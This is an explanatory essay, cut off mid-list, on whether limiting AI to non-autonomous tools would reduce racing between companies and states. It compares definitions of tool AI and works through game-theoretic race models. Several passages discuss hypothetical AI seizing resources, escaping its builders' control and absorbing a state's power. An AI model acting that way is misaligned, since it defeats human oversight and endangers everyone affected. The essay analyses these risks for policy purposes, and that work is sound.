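# Whether restricting AI to non-autonomous tools reduces competitive racing

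## What counts as a tool, an agent and a race

Some AI researchers and campaigners propose that companies and states build powerful AI as a tool under human control, and hold off on building general-purpose systems that act on their own. Their main reason is safety, but they also claim that if nobody is building autonomous general AI, rival companies and states have less to gain from being first, and so less reason to skimp on safety. Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, and Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, each set out a version of the proposal. Both are physicists who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, and both direct the proposal against artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They use "tool" in different senses, however, and neither sense quite matches that of the person who brought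 the term into the debate.

### Displaying a plan and carrying it out

That person was Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In May 2011 he began an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worked on AI safety. The essayist Gwern, whose *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is the best-known attack on the idea, traces it to the same exchange. In the transcript they edited together (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Karnofsky asks why a computer that could work out the consequences of every possible action could not simply report them. Tallinn replies that the computation itself would have to be safe, since a powerful enough machine might seize vast resources to produce or test its answer.

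Karnofsky defined a tool by writing out its program. The program builds a scoring function from the user's request, predicts the outcome of each possible action from a fixed body of data, and scores each outcome. It then reports the action with the highest score but does not carry it out.

A year later Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, turned the sketch into a definition. A tool and an agent share their first step, which is to calculate the action A that would maximise some parameter P, given existing data D:

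A = argmax over actions a of P(a, given D)

They differ in the second step. An agent executes A, whereas a tool summarises the calculation for its user by reporting what A is, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions also score well.

His example was Google Maps. The software scores several routes by distance, likely traffic and other factors, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the screen. Some software can run as either a tool or an agent. Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, spoke its answers aloud on the television show *Jeopardy!*, but its operators could instead have had it list its top candidate answers with their scores.

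This definition doesn't limit how intelligent a system is or how many subjects it covers. Karnofsky thought a full "tool-AGI" was possible and should be the default picture of how AGI would work. He had told Tallinn that it would be "enormously dangerous" because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted. But he denied that it would have any reason to trick the user or act behind the user's back.

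The line between displaying and executing is clear in theory, but Karnofsky blurred it a little. A tool's data stays fixed, so a tool that needs more data can only recommend collecting it. But he allowed that developers might, with experience, drop some of the steps at which a person reviews those recommendations. Each dropped step makes the system somewhat more like an agent. Autonomy is therefore a matter of degree, defined by how far a system chooses and carries out actions without human approval.

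### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Agents were already common in 2012, and most were mundane. In the discussion under *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), a repost of the passage on tools, one reader mentioned scripts that check servers and send an email when something breaks, and the robot that cleaned the reader's living room. Another listed aircraft autopilots, guided missiles and high-frequency trading programs. All of these act without a person approving each step, yet hardly anyone would call them AGI, which suggests that autonomy alone is the wrong thing to worry about.

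Aguirre sorts systems by three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He expands AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" and applies the term only to systems that have all three at or above the level of top human experts. He says only people currently combine all three.

*Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, gives an example of each of the three properties on its own. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, but neither general nor especially capable. A small language model is general, but it is weak and does not act. DeepMind's AlphaGo is superb at Go, the only game it plays, and is easy to control. The chapter treats such systems as the least problematic. Systems that combine two of the properties, such as a smart, general but passive "oracle" that answers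 questions and leaves any action to people, are more useful but riskier, and will take major efforts to manage. The chapter proposes barring only systems that combine all three, and says developers should take enormous care as they approach that combination.

Under this scheme, "narrow" and "non-autonomous" are different restrictions, although people often use the terms interchangeably. A self-driving car is narrow because it does one job, and autonomous because it does that job without asking the passenger to approve each turn. A question-answering language model is general and not autonomous. A rule against generality would therefore ban the model but not the car, while a rule against autonomy would ban only the car. The proposals discussed here mostly target systems that are both general and autonomous, so the car and the model could both stay on the market.

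The boundaries are less sharp than in the diagram of three overlapping circles. Aguirre concedes in a footnote that greatly increasing any one property tends to increase the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests that developers might deliberately train models to plan poorly, or build oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Even the self-driving car is narrow only in name, because driving reliably enough for public roads takes a great deal of general knowledge about the world.

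His own category of "Tool AI" also includes some agents. He lists "competent but narrow and controllable agents" among its examples, along with coding assistants and research tools. He requires "meaningful human control", which means that people must stay closely involved and must not hand key decisions to the system, and that, to the extent the system acts alone, its makers must guarantee limits on what it can do. A guarantee here means a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe that number.

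### Tegmark's definition and the objection to it

Tegmark defines tool AI by control, as "AI that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals". He includes autonomous driving, and also today's military AI, because military leaders do not want to lose control of their technology. AGI falls outside the definition only because nobody yet knows how to control it. If a company found out how and could demonstrate it, its AGI would count as tool AI, and the company could sell it at a great profit.

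In 2011, Karnofsky remarked that Google Maps does not drive your car unless you hook the car up to it, which he called "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Tegmark now gives a car driven by software as one example of a tool.

A commenter named Gordon soon challenged Tegmark's definition, asking about the many arguments that tool AI only looks safer than other AI. Tegmark answered that he had defined tools as controllable, so a system without a quantitative guarantee of control would fail the safety standard and regulators would prohibit its release. The burden of proof would lie with the company, as it does for makers of aircraft and drugs. In his post, he cites approval figures of a jet-engine failure rate below 0.0001% per hour and a reactor meltdown risk below 0.0001% per year, which suggests he means the standard to be demanding.

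Gordon was not satisfied with the reply, and wrote that most people who hear "tool AI" think of something like a hammer, which does nothing on its own initiative. Tegmark's definition leaves out agency, so an AI that operated independently would qualify as long as somebody could in some sense control it. The term seemed to Gordon like a new label for what the field already calls safe or aligned AI, and the proposal seemed to amount to "build AI safely", without enough detail to act on.

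Gordon is right about usage. The glossary entry *Tool AI* (last edited in 2025) on LessWrong, the forum where most of this argument has taken place, contrasts a tool with an agent that has its own goal-seeking behaviour, and credits the term to Karnofsky. But his complaint goes a bit too far on substance. A rule that keeps every system off the market until its maker proves control has a good deal of content, and it could be stricter than a ban on agents. Another commenter asked where o1-preview, a reasoning model that OpenAI had just released, would fit. It was hard to see how anyone could give confident quantitative guarantees for it, so the rule might ban a system that mostly answers questions. Tegmark accepted a similar consequence when a third commenter objected that even a benign "superassistant" was one query away from producing catastrophic code. He replied that reasonable standards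 would presumably ban completely unrestricted superassistants as well, and allow more limited ones.

The three definitions, applied to the same five systems, give these results:

| System | Karnofsky | Aguirre | Tegmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner that displays a map | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| Auction-bidding bot | Agent | Tool | Tool, if controllable |
| Self-driving car | Agent | Tool, given guaranteed limits | Tool |
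| Highly capable model that only answers questions | Tool | Tool, under close management | Tool only with proof of control |
| Highly capable general agent with proven control | Agent | Barred for now | Tool |

The last two rows matter most for competition. Under Karnofsky's definition, a limit to tools restricts all agents, even those their makers can control, but doesn't restrict question-answering systems, however powerful they become. Under Tegmark's, it restricts any system, agent or not, that hasn't been proven controllable. The first company to prove it could control a general agent would then be free to sell it while its rivals waited. Companies would therefore still gain from being first, though they would be competing to prove control. Tegmark presents this incentive to work on control as a merit of his plan.

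A definition close to Karnofsky's is also more logical when the question is about racing. If "tool" just means AI that people have shown they can control, a world limited to tools is safe more or less by definition, and we learn nothing about what autonomy contributes. It is better to define tool AI as AI that produces information or does bounded work for a person who makes the consequential decisions. An agent is then an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on the world without a person approving each step. A tool limit is a rule or agreement that permits tool AI and forbids or restricts general autonomous agents, but leaves the auction bot and the self-driving car unrestricted.

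### Races, and who keeps the limit

The kind of race that worries people here is competition in which each side gives up safety or caution to stay ahead of the others. Two companies that hurry to improve their products are not racing in this sense if they still test them as carefully as they would have without the competition.

Aguirre describes a commercial race and a geopolitical one, with different prizes. Companies want to automate labour. One that could do so across the economy might capture a significant fraction of the world's economic output, which he puts at $100 trillion a year. Because the technology is general, a company need not choose one industry to target. Governments talk publicly about economic and scientific leadership, but he says they privately see AGI as a possible military revolution on the scale of nuclear weapons, and fear that a rival will gain a decisive strategic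 advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else.

Racing has been part of the debate over tool AI since the term was introduced, but it first came up as an objection to the idea. In 2012 Karnofsky described an objection he had heard from others, that people would build agents anyway to gain power quickly and outpace other teams. He replied that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of shortsighted greed, and that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He did not claim that preferring tools would reduce competition.

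Karnofsky's exchange with Tallinn points to the opposite worry. Tallinn asked whether several groups, each running its own powerful question-answering system, would be under enormous strategic pressure to improve their system's predictions, cut the time it spent idle between human requests, and sabotage the other groups' systems. Karnofsky agreed, especially about the sabotage. He thought that switching on such a system a day before anyone else could be a decisive advantage, since its owner could use it to develop superweapons. He did not find the pressure very relevant, because he expected the first reckless owner to win before a contest could develop. Still, on this account tools alone could be worth racing for. The idle time that Tallinn expected rivals to cut is also when a person reads the output and decides what to do, which is the safeguard that makes the system a tool.

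Who keeps the limit matters just as much. A limit is mutual if all serious rivals keep it, and unilateral if a single company or state keeps it while the others carry on. A claim about one does not carry over to the other. If all rivals give up agents, none of them can win the contest over agents, but if one company gives them up alone, the others can still win and have one fewer competitor. A national law that binds every AI company in the country is a mutual limit among those companies but a unilateral one in relation to foreign competitors.

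One of the first comments on Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) imagined that in 2080 a student with $200 could buy enough computing power to build a dangerous agent in a week, and asked whether anyone would be comfortable relying on "a mere gentleman's agreement" not to. Tegmark tries to avoid relying on such an agreement, at least at first. Under his plan, the United States and China would each adopt safety standards out of national self-interest, as countries do for medicines, then harmonise them and jointly press the rest of the world to follow. The limits would therefore start as unilateral and are meant to become mutual later. He thinks self-interest is enough because every participant would lose a race to uncontrolled AGI.

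A commenter asked him what he would recommend if compelling evidence emerged that China would not cooperate. The commenter thought the United States could then only try to build AGI first, or hold back and hope that China changed course. The second option is a unilateral limit, and a state that adopted it would be relying on its rival's good sense.

How much companies would give up under either kind of limit depends on when it is adopted. In 2024 Tegmark was already describing the most capable systems as hybrids, in which software called a scaffold connects a language model to long-term memory, databases and other programs. In March 2025 Aguirre wrote that general-purpose AI still mostly served as an assistant and did not generally take actions on its own, partly by design but largely because the systems were not yet competent enough to be trusted with complicated tasks. He added that this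 was changing. AI companies had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent", and OpenAI had just introduced Deep Research, an assistant that carries out many steps of internet research by itself. Until about then, a tool limit would mostly have stopped companies from building something that did not work very well. Under a limit adopted in late 2026, more than a year and a half later, companies would have to withdraw agents they had already released as well as refrain from building new ones.

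## What makes competitors cut safety, according to the formal models

Whether a tool limit would reduce racing depends on why competitors race. Researchers have studied this with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Their models mostly assume that precautions slow a project down, so a competitor that takes fewer precautions is more likely to finish first. Nobody designed the models to assess a tool limit, but they show which quantities a limit would have to change to reduce racing. They also suggest that some of the likely changes would make competitors less careful.

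### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that later ones build on. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team that chooses s = 0.7 therefore lowers its score by 0.7 and, if it still wins, runs a 30% risk of disaster.

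A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The variable e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. Precautions lower a team's score by at most one point, so skimping on them can win the race when µ is small but gains a team little when µ is large, because capability then mostly decides the race.

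Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know about one another.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The paper compares this to the position of AI researchers at the time, who knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams then choose the same s. A team that cuts its precautions by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s·e more to it than losing. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(e·n). If µ/(e·n) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

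If each team knows only its own capability, stronger teams take more precautions. With two teams, the equilibrium is s = c/(1 + e), again up to a maximum of 1. A disaster is most likely when both teams are weak, because the winner will then have taken few precautions.

When everyone's capability is public, only the gap between the top two teams matters. Call the leader's lead D, and suppose the leader chooses safety s. To overtake it, the rival must choose a safety level just below s − D. It would then win and could expect a payoff of about s − D. If it stands aside, the leader wins and the rival can expect (1 − e)s. Undercutting the leader therefore pays when

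s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

So the leader can set its safety to at most D/e, or 1 if D/e is more than 1. It has no reason to go lower, since it is already winning and less safety would only add to its own risk. This matches the paper's result for the top team.

These are the probabilities of disaster that the paper's formulas give for a few sets of values:

| Teams and values | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
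|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

How the percentages change matters more than their values, which are not forecasts because nobody knows what µ or e is for real AI companies. Lower enmity and a larger µ both reduce the risk, whatever the teams know. More teams usually increase it, but when µ is large and teams know only their own capability, extra teams reduce it by making a weak winner less likely. The authors were surprised to find that knowledge increases the risk, with complete ignorance always the safest case.

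### When a lead does not guarantee victory

In this first model a score of 0.51 always beats a score of 0.50. Real research involves more luck than that, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a peer-reviewed article, add it. Two states compete, each with a performance k equal to its capability minus its safety. State 1 wins with probability

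exp(m·k1) / (exp(m·k1) + exp(m·k2)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race, or how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. A state that is ahead by 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m = 1, 73% of the time if m = 5 and 88% of the time if m = 10. The payoffs are the same as before. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins and the leader's safety is again D/e, which makes the 2013 model an extreme case of this one.

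Risk generally rises with decisiveness (m). If m is close to zero, a state that sacrifices safety gains almost no extra chance of winning, so both states choose complete safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk always increases with m when capabilities are unknown or private, unless the risk is zero. For public capabilities, they prove only that risk is higher at the top of the range of m than at the bottom. In their simulations, risk rises sharply and then dips slightly once m passes about 20.

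They expect decisiveness to be low when researchers must search a wide space of ideas, and high when a new technology builds on an existing one. Their example of a race that moved from low to high decisiveness is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries still published important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast how long the remaining work would take. It then greatly increased its spending, and later went ahead with the Trinity test even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere. This history fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because the United States had also entered the war in the meantime.

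The article's main result is that learning each other's capabilities can make rivals either more or less careful. If they are far apart, both can be careful because the laggard has little hope of overtaking. Rivals who discover that they are close each cut safety steeply to get ahead. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness, m. In a simulation with e = 0.9 and µ = 1.44, public information is safer than private information when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6.

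The article gives a Cold War example of each effect. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States knew it was narrowly behind and launched its own satellite within four months. But in the missile race, the harm came from secrecy. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4.

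Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, each state bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit, so both take fewer. When neither state knows its capability and e = 1, making the loser's conduct matter as much as the winner's halves the level of safety in their formula.

### Pausing, racing and the two dilemmas

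The models so far let competitors choose any level of safety, but not whether to compete at all. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) instead model a choice between pausing and racing. They examine whether a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could be in a state's own interest. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and Aguirre, whose proposal for a tool limit appeared above, is a co-author.

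Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose to pause (s = 1) or race (s = 0.85). Racing therefore carries a 15% risk of catastrophe for the state that wins, and pausing carries none. The authors based the 15% figure on surveys in which between 38% and 51.4% of AI researchers put the chance of such outcomes at 10% or more. The figure is a reasonable guess, but the surveys didn't measure it.

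Four other quantities matter:

- D is the gap in capability between the frontrunner and the laggard.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A state that loses safely gets 1 − W, so W does the same job as enmity.
- C is the cost of losing control of the AI, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. It can be greater than 1, so a catastrophe can be far worse than defeat.
- σ is uncertainty about the technology. A larger σ makes a given lead count for less, so it works like low decisiveness.

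If both states pause or both race, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−D/σ)). A state that races while the other pauses gets a boost worth 0.15 of extra capability. For two equal states with σ = 0.1, that raises the racer's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. Each state's expected payoff is

(chance of winning) × [own s − (1 − own s)·C] + (chance of losing) × [rival's s × (1 − W) − (1 − rival's s)·C].

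Here is what that formula gives one of two equal states, with σ = 0.1 throughout:

| What the two states do | C = 1, W = 1 | C = 1, W = 0.7 | C = 3, W = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Both race | 0.28 | 0.40 | −0.03 |
| It pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | 0.27 | −0.19 |
| Kind of game | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma | Trust dilemma |

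The first column is a prisoner's dilemma. A state does better by racing whether its rival pauses (0.57 against 0.50) or races (0.28 against 0.06). Both states therefore race and get 0.28, although both would have preferred the 0.50 from a joint pause. The other two columns are trust dilemmas, in which a state does best to match its rival. Joint pausing and joint racing are both stable there, and a state will race if it doubts that its rival will pause.

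Writers disagree about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham, Kavner and Moon describe it as one in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, rejects that description, and Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race is a trust dilemma. The table suggests that the dispute is about the values of C and W, because a modest change in either is enough to turn one game into the other within the same model.

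Roussel and colleagues divide the possibilities into four "worlds". With equal states, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, their formulas give boundaries at C = 1.6 and C = 8.9. Below 1.6, in Preemption, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in Trust. Above 8.9, in Safe Harmony, each state pauses even if the other races, because it fears an uncontrolled AI more than defeat. Tegmark thinks every participant would lose a race to uncontrolled AGI, which in effect places the real world in Safe Harmony.

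The remaining world, Subversion, occurs only when the two competitors are unequal. If D = 0.2 and C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, since it has a good chance of winning anyway. The laggard races because the frontrunner's pause gives it a chance to win.

In the model, equal states find a tool limit much harder to adopt alone than together. A state will join a mutual pause once C passes 1.6, but it will pause while its rival races only if C is above 8.9. Cutting the winner's advantage to W = 0.7 lowers these thresholds to 0.8 and 5.9, but pausing alone still requires a much higher C.

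The authors argue that governments' estimates of C have been rising since 2023, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the founding of national AI safety institutes. This is evidence of concern, but it doesn't show whether any government would give up a lead because of it.

### What a tool limit would change

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes conditions under which states race to deploy AGI even though they expect doing so to leave them worse off. It argues that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs. Restricting AI to non-autonomous tools would reduce racing only if it changed either the payoffs or the competitors' positions.

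If two rivals know each other's capabilities, and the lead is D = 0.2 and enmity is e = 1, the leader can keep its safety at D/e = 0.2, which means an 80% risk of disaster. If a mutual tool limit halves enmity, because losing to a rival with better tools is less frightening than losing to one with a superhuman agent, safety doubles to 0.4. But the limit also caps what anyone may build, so laggards can catch up with a leader that has stopped at the cap. If the lead also halves, to 0.1, safety returns to 0.2. If the lead halves and enmity stays at 1, safety drops to 0.1. In this model, a mutual limit makes the leader safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

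#### The loser's loss

According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, enmity can come from existing hostility between states or from a technology so powerful that losing the race is dangerous in itself. With a less powerful technology, such as their example of a new fighter jet, even bitter enemies would not sacrifice much safety to get it first, because the loser would be only a little worse off than the winner. Limiting AI to non-autonomous tools could reduce the second source of enmity but would not affect the first.

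Making defeat less painful can make racers more careful, but it can also make a race easier to start. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models whether states would keep an agreement or defect, and treats being overpowered by a rival state as equal to a catastrophe. The paper says this is probably unrealistic, since states would likely rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. Correcting this assumption could make defection more tempting, especially when the risk of catastrophe is low, because a state that started a race and lost would lose less.

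#### Decisiveness

Restricting AI to tools could raise or lower decisiveness, meaning how much a small lead affects who wins. If tools benefit everyone who has reasonably good ones, a small lead matters little. But a limit also keeps developers improving existing products, and Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a small lead to matter most under those conditions. The limit might therefore reduce the prize while making the contest for it more predictable.

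#### The lead, and what rivals know about it

Although a shrinking lead looks harmful in the worked example, it can help sustain an agreement to stop altogether. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, two equal states can sustain a joint pause once C exceeds 1.6. If one of them is ahead by 0.2, C has to exceed 3.6, because the laggard has more to gain by breaking the pause. A common ceiling would therefore make a limit easier to keep, but would leave the rivals close together if the limit broke down.

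*Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe, gives another reason not to treat a large lead as protection. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the same line of work found that a larger gap between bitter rivals increases the risk.

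Any inspection to check compliance with a tool limit would also show rivals how capable each other's systems are. This public information would do the most harm if the inspectors found everyone close to the limit and a small lead were enough to win.

#### The number of contenders and the reward for skimping

A ceiling that stays in place gives more companies time to reach it. In the 2013 model, when nobody knows anyone's capability and µ = e = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 80%. But companies interested only in autonomous AGI might leave the contest.

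Limiting AI to tools could also change how far a team gets ahead by skimping on safety. Armstrong and colleagues thought little could be done about µ, because the technology largely determines it. Their best suggestion was to steer research toward approaches where taking risks brings little advantage. If tools are such an approach, limiting AI to them would follow that advice, but whether they are is an empirical question that can't be settled from the model.

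#### The harm that haste causes

A rushed tool will presumably do less damage than a rushed agent, but competitors with less to fear from a disaster also have less reason to be careful. In the table of payoffs, lowering C from 3 to 1 with W = 1 turns a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly find that safety never falls, and may rise, when disasters become more damaging to the states involved.

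A tool limit can raise or lower the total risk. Suppose it halves the chance of disaster that comes with any given cut in precautions. The calculation here reworks the two-team inequality on that assumption and is not in the 2013 paper. The rival now has less to fear from dropping all its precautions, so the leader must cut more of its own to stay ahead of a rival that does. With e = 0.5 and D = 0.2, the leader's safety drops from 0.4 to 0.2, but the risk of disaster still falls from 60% to 40%. With D = 0.4, where the leader was already careful, safety drops from 0.8 to 0.4 and the risk rises from 20% to 30%.

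#### A limit that only one side keeps

All of this assumes that every serious rival keeps to the limit. If only the leader gives up agents, it loses capability and its rival doesn't. If its lead falls from 0.2 to 0.05 as a result, it can hold its safety at only 0.05 when e = 1.

In the 2013 model, a leader can fare better by withdrawing completely. With two teams, the remaining one has nobody to beat and chooses complete safety, so the team that left gets 1 − e. At e = 0.5 that is 0.5, which is better than the 0.4 it could expect by staying in with D = 0.2. At e = 1 it gets nothing. The result also requires that there is no third contender and that the rival believes the team that left can't quickly come back. Neither condition looks likely to hold, with several companies at the frontier and agents already on the market.

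### Adding an option to build only tools

None of these models includes the option of building AI tools but not agents. In the first two, every competitor develops the dangerous technology and chooses only how carefully to do it. Roussel and colleagues come closer by including a pause, but they leave out whatever a state would earn from AI tools during it.

That gap is easy to fill. Let t be the value of the tools that a state uses whether it pauses or races, and loses only in a catastrophe. The following line is an extension made here, not a result from their paper. A state will keep to a joint pause if

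C + t ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × [1 − exp(−(1 − s)/σ)] × (1 − P) − 1,

where s is the racer's safety level, 0.85, and P is the state's chance of winning if both pause. The right-hand side is the authors' own threshold, which comes to 1.6 for equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. Tools worth t = 0.5 reduce the C that a joint pause requires from 1.6 to 1.1. They help because they give the state more to lose.

Tool benefits do little to hold an agreement together unless a state that breaks the limit loses them, for instance because the other parties cut off its supply of chips. With that penalty, every 0.1 of tool benefit reduces the required C by about 0.8 for the same pair of states, instead of 0.1. The penalty makes the loss certain, whereas without it a racer loses its tools only if it wins and the AI escapes control, which happens about 12% of the time.

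However, a permanent tool limit would be harder to sustain than a pause. In the model, a pause only makes the race safe, and one of the two states still wins, so a joint pause is worth 0.50 to each when W = 1. Under a permanent limit, neither state wins. If each state gets a payoff T from a tools-only world, and a state that breaks away is sure to win, the limit holds only when T is at least 0.85 − 0.15C. With C = 1, each state would have to get 70% of the value of a safe win from a tools-only world, including the value of not being dominated by the other.

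Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study firms that do keep earning while they hold back. At every moment, two firms each choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, below the firms' top speed. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's rises.

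Two firms that start level, and just at the edge of what is safe, earn at least as much by keeping pace with safety research as by racing if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

Here λ is the effective risk of disaster per unit of time when both firms race, and the right-hand side is the extra growth in profit that racing brings. But firms don't always choose what is most profitable for them jointly. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium Fudenberg and Koh find. If it is moderate, the firms may settle into either racing or pacing, and if it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium. Pacing is also harder to sustain if a firm can build new capabilities in secret for some time before deploying them.

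This is the closest published analogue to a tool limit, except that firms can keep advancing as safety research catches up. Holding back therefore delays them without losing them the whole prize. Capabilities already ahead of safety research continue to create risk during a pause, so a late ban on new agents would leave the danger from existing ones in place.

The race models also assume that each side picks a known level of safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even people who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. Two companies might each believe they had chosen s = 0.9 when one was really at 0.5. Roussel and colleagues add that their model treats each country as a single rational actor, although its leaders also have to win elections.

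Finally, a company may skimp on safety without any race to be first. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the cost of automating work to fall much faster than the cost of checking it, because checking takes human time. Firms then profit by deploying agents whose work nobody has verified, and the rest of society bears part of the risk. In the three race models, a company without competitors would have no reason to do this. A tool limit would address the problem directly, since a person would still have to make the consequential decisions, but a company could save that person's time by breaking the limit.

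## The argument that a tool limit would lower the stakes

In the race models, the winner's advantage is a number that the modeller picks. Supporters of a tool limit think governments could change it. Their case is spread across Tegmark's *The Hopium Wars* and several essays by Aguirre, and it comes down to five premises:

1. Companies will probably build AGI before anyone knows how to control it.
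2. A state that builds an AGI it can't control loses its power to the AI, so finishing first is no better than finishing second.
3. Each state therefore gains by banning uncontrollable AGI at home, whatever its rivals do.
4. Tools would supply most of what people want from AGI, and would leave rival states unable to conquer one another.
5. Once governments understand this, they will adopt national safety standards, harmonise them, and press other countries to follow.

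These premises contain two separate reasons to stop racing, which supporters often treat as one. First, if every serious rival keeps to tools, the winner gets only better tools, so losing matters less. Second, if rivals come to believe that an AGI would escape its builder's control, they stop wanting one, even with no limit in force. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, keeping to tools lowers W, the winner's advantage, while the belief that AGI is ruinous raises C, the cost of losing control. Lowering W requires an agreement that holds, and raising C requires persuading both sides.

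### Whether anyone could control the winning system

Tegmark calls the contest a suicide race because he thinks the first side to finish would ruin both, whereas the winner of an arms race at least comes out ahead of its rival. His evidence is mostly that forecasts of AGI have moved closer while control has proved harder than many researchers expected. He says most work on aligning language models has trained them to avoid harmful statements rather than harmful goals. He also expects the first AGI to combine a language model with other software, and thinks there is barely any research on controlling such hybrids.

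He challenged readers to produce a plan for controlling such an AI. He added that a company claiming to have a secret plan must be lying, because a company with a real plan would share it so that a rival who won the race could keep control of its AI.

Several readers did offer plans. Noosphere89, a commenter, suggested training a model on large amounts of synthetic text illustrating human values before it became capable enough to fool its evaluators. Another reader proposed software that would make an agent predict the consequences of any major action and compare them with written ethical rules. Tegmark replied to Noosphere89 that the plan had no theorems or proofs, and no numerical limits on risk such as regulators demand for aircraft and reactors.

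Requiring proof that an AI can be controlled is a reasonable standard for allowing it onto the market. The standard gives weaker support to an argument about incentives, because a government deciding whether to race only has to think that control has a decent chance of working.

A later essay by Aguirre, *Control Inversion*, makes the stronger claim that control of superintelligence is essentially unattainable. The essay defines meaningful control as the ability to understand the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. It argues that control is inherently adversarial, and that people would eventually lose any constraints they had placed on a system faster, more strategic and more capable than they are, even if it were perfectly aligned. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre had already described superintelligent systems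 that work hundreds of times faster than people and form groups larger and more effective than any human ones. Such systems would absorb the power of a state that built them rather than add to it.

Some people inside the leading companies take this argument seriously. Jack Clark of Anthropic, which Tegmark accuses of racing, wrote in his newsletter Import AI that the essay "gestures at some of the hardest parts of AI safety".

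But *Control Inversion* is about superintelligence, and a tool limit would also forbid general agents that fall far short of it. Companies already sell agents that they can stop and correct. A government could accept the essay's whole argument and still want the best human-level agents before its rivals had them. The claim that nobody wins is much harder to defend for those agents. Tegmark's definition of a tool avoids this problem by including any provably controllable agent, but his limit would then not apply to the agents most worth having.

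### What makes AGI worth racing for

The idea of a smaller prize depends on what AGI would give its owner that tools would not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out four assumptions behind the view that a country should race:

- AGI is feasible soon.
- Whoever controls AGI while rivals don't gets a decisive strategic advantage over them.
- National security depends on who gets that advantage.
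- Some rival is already racing, or probably will.

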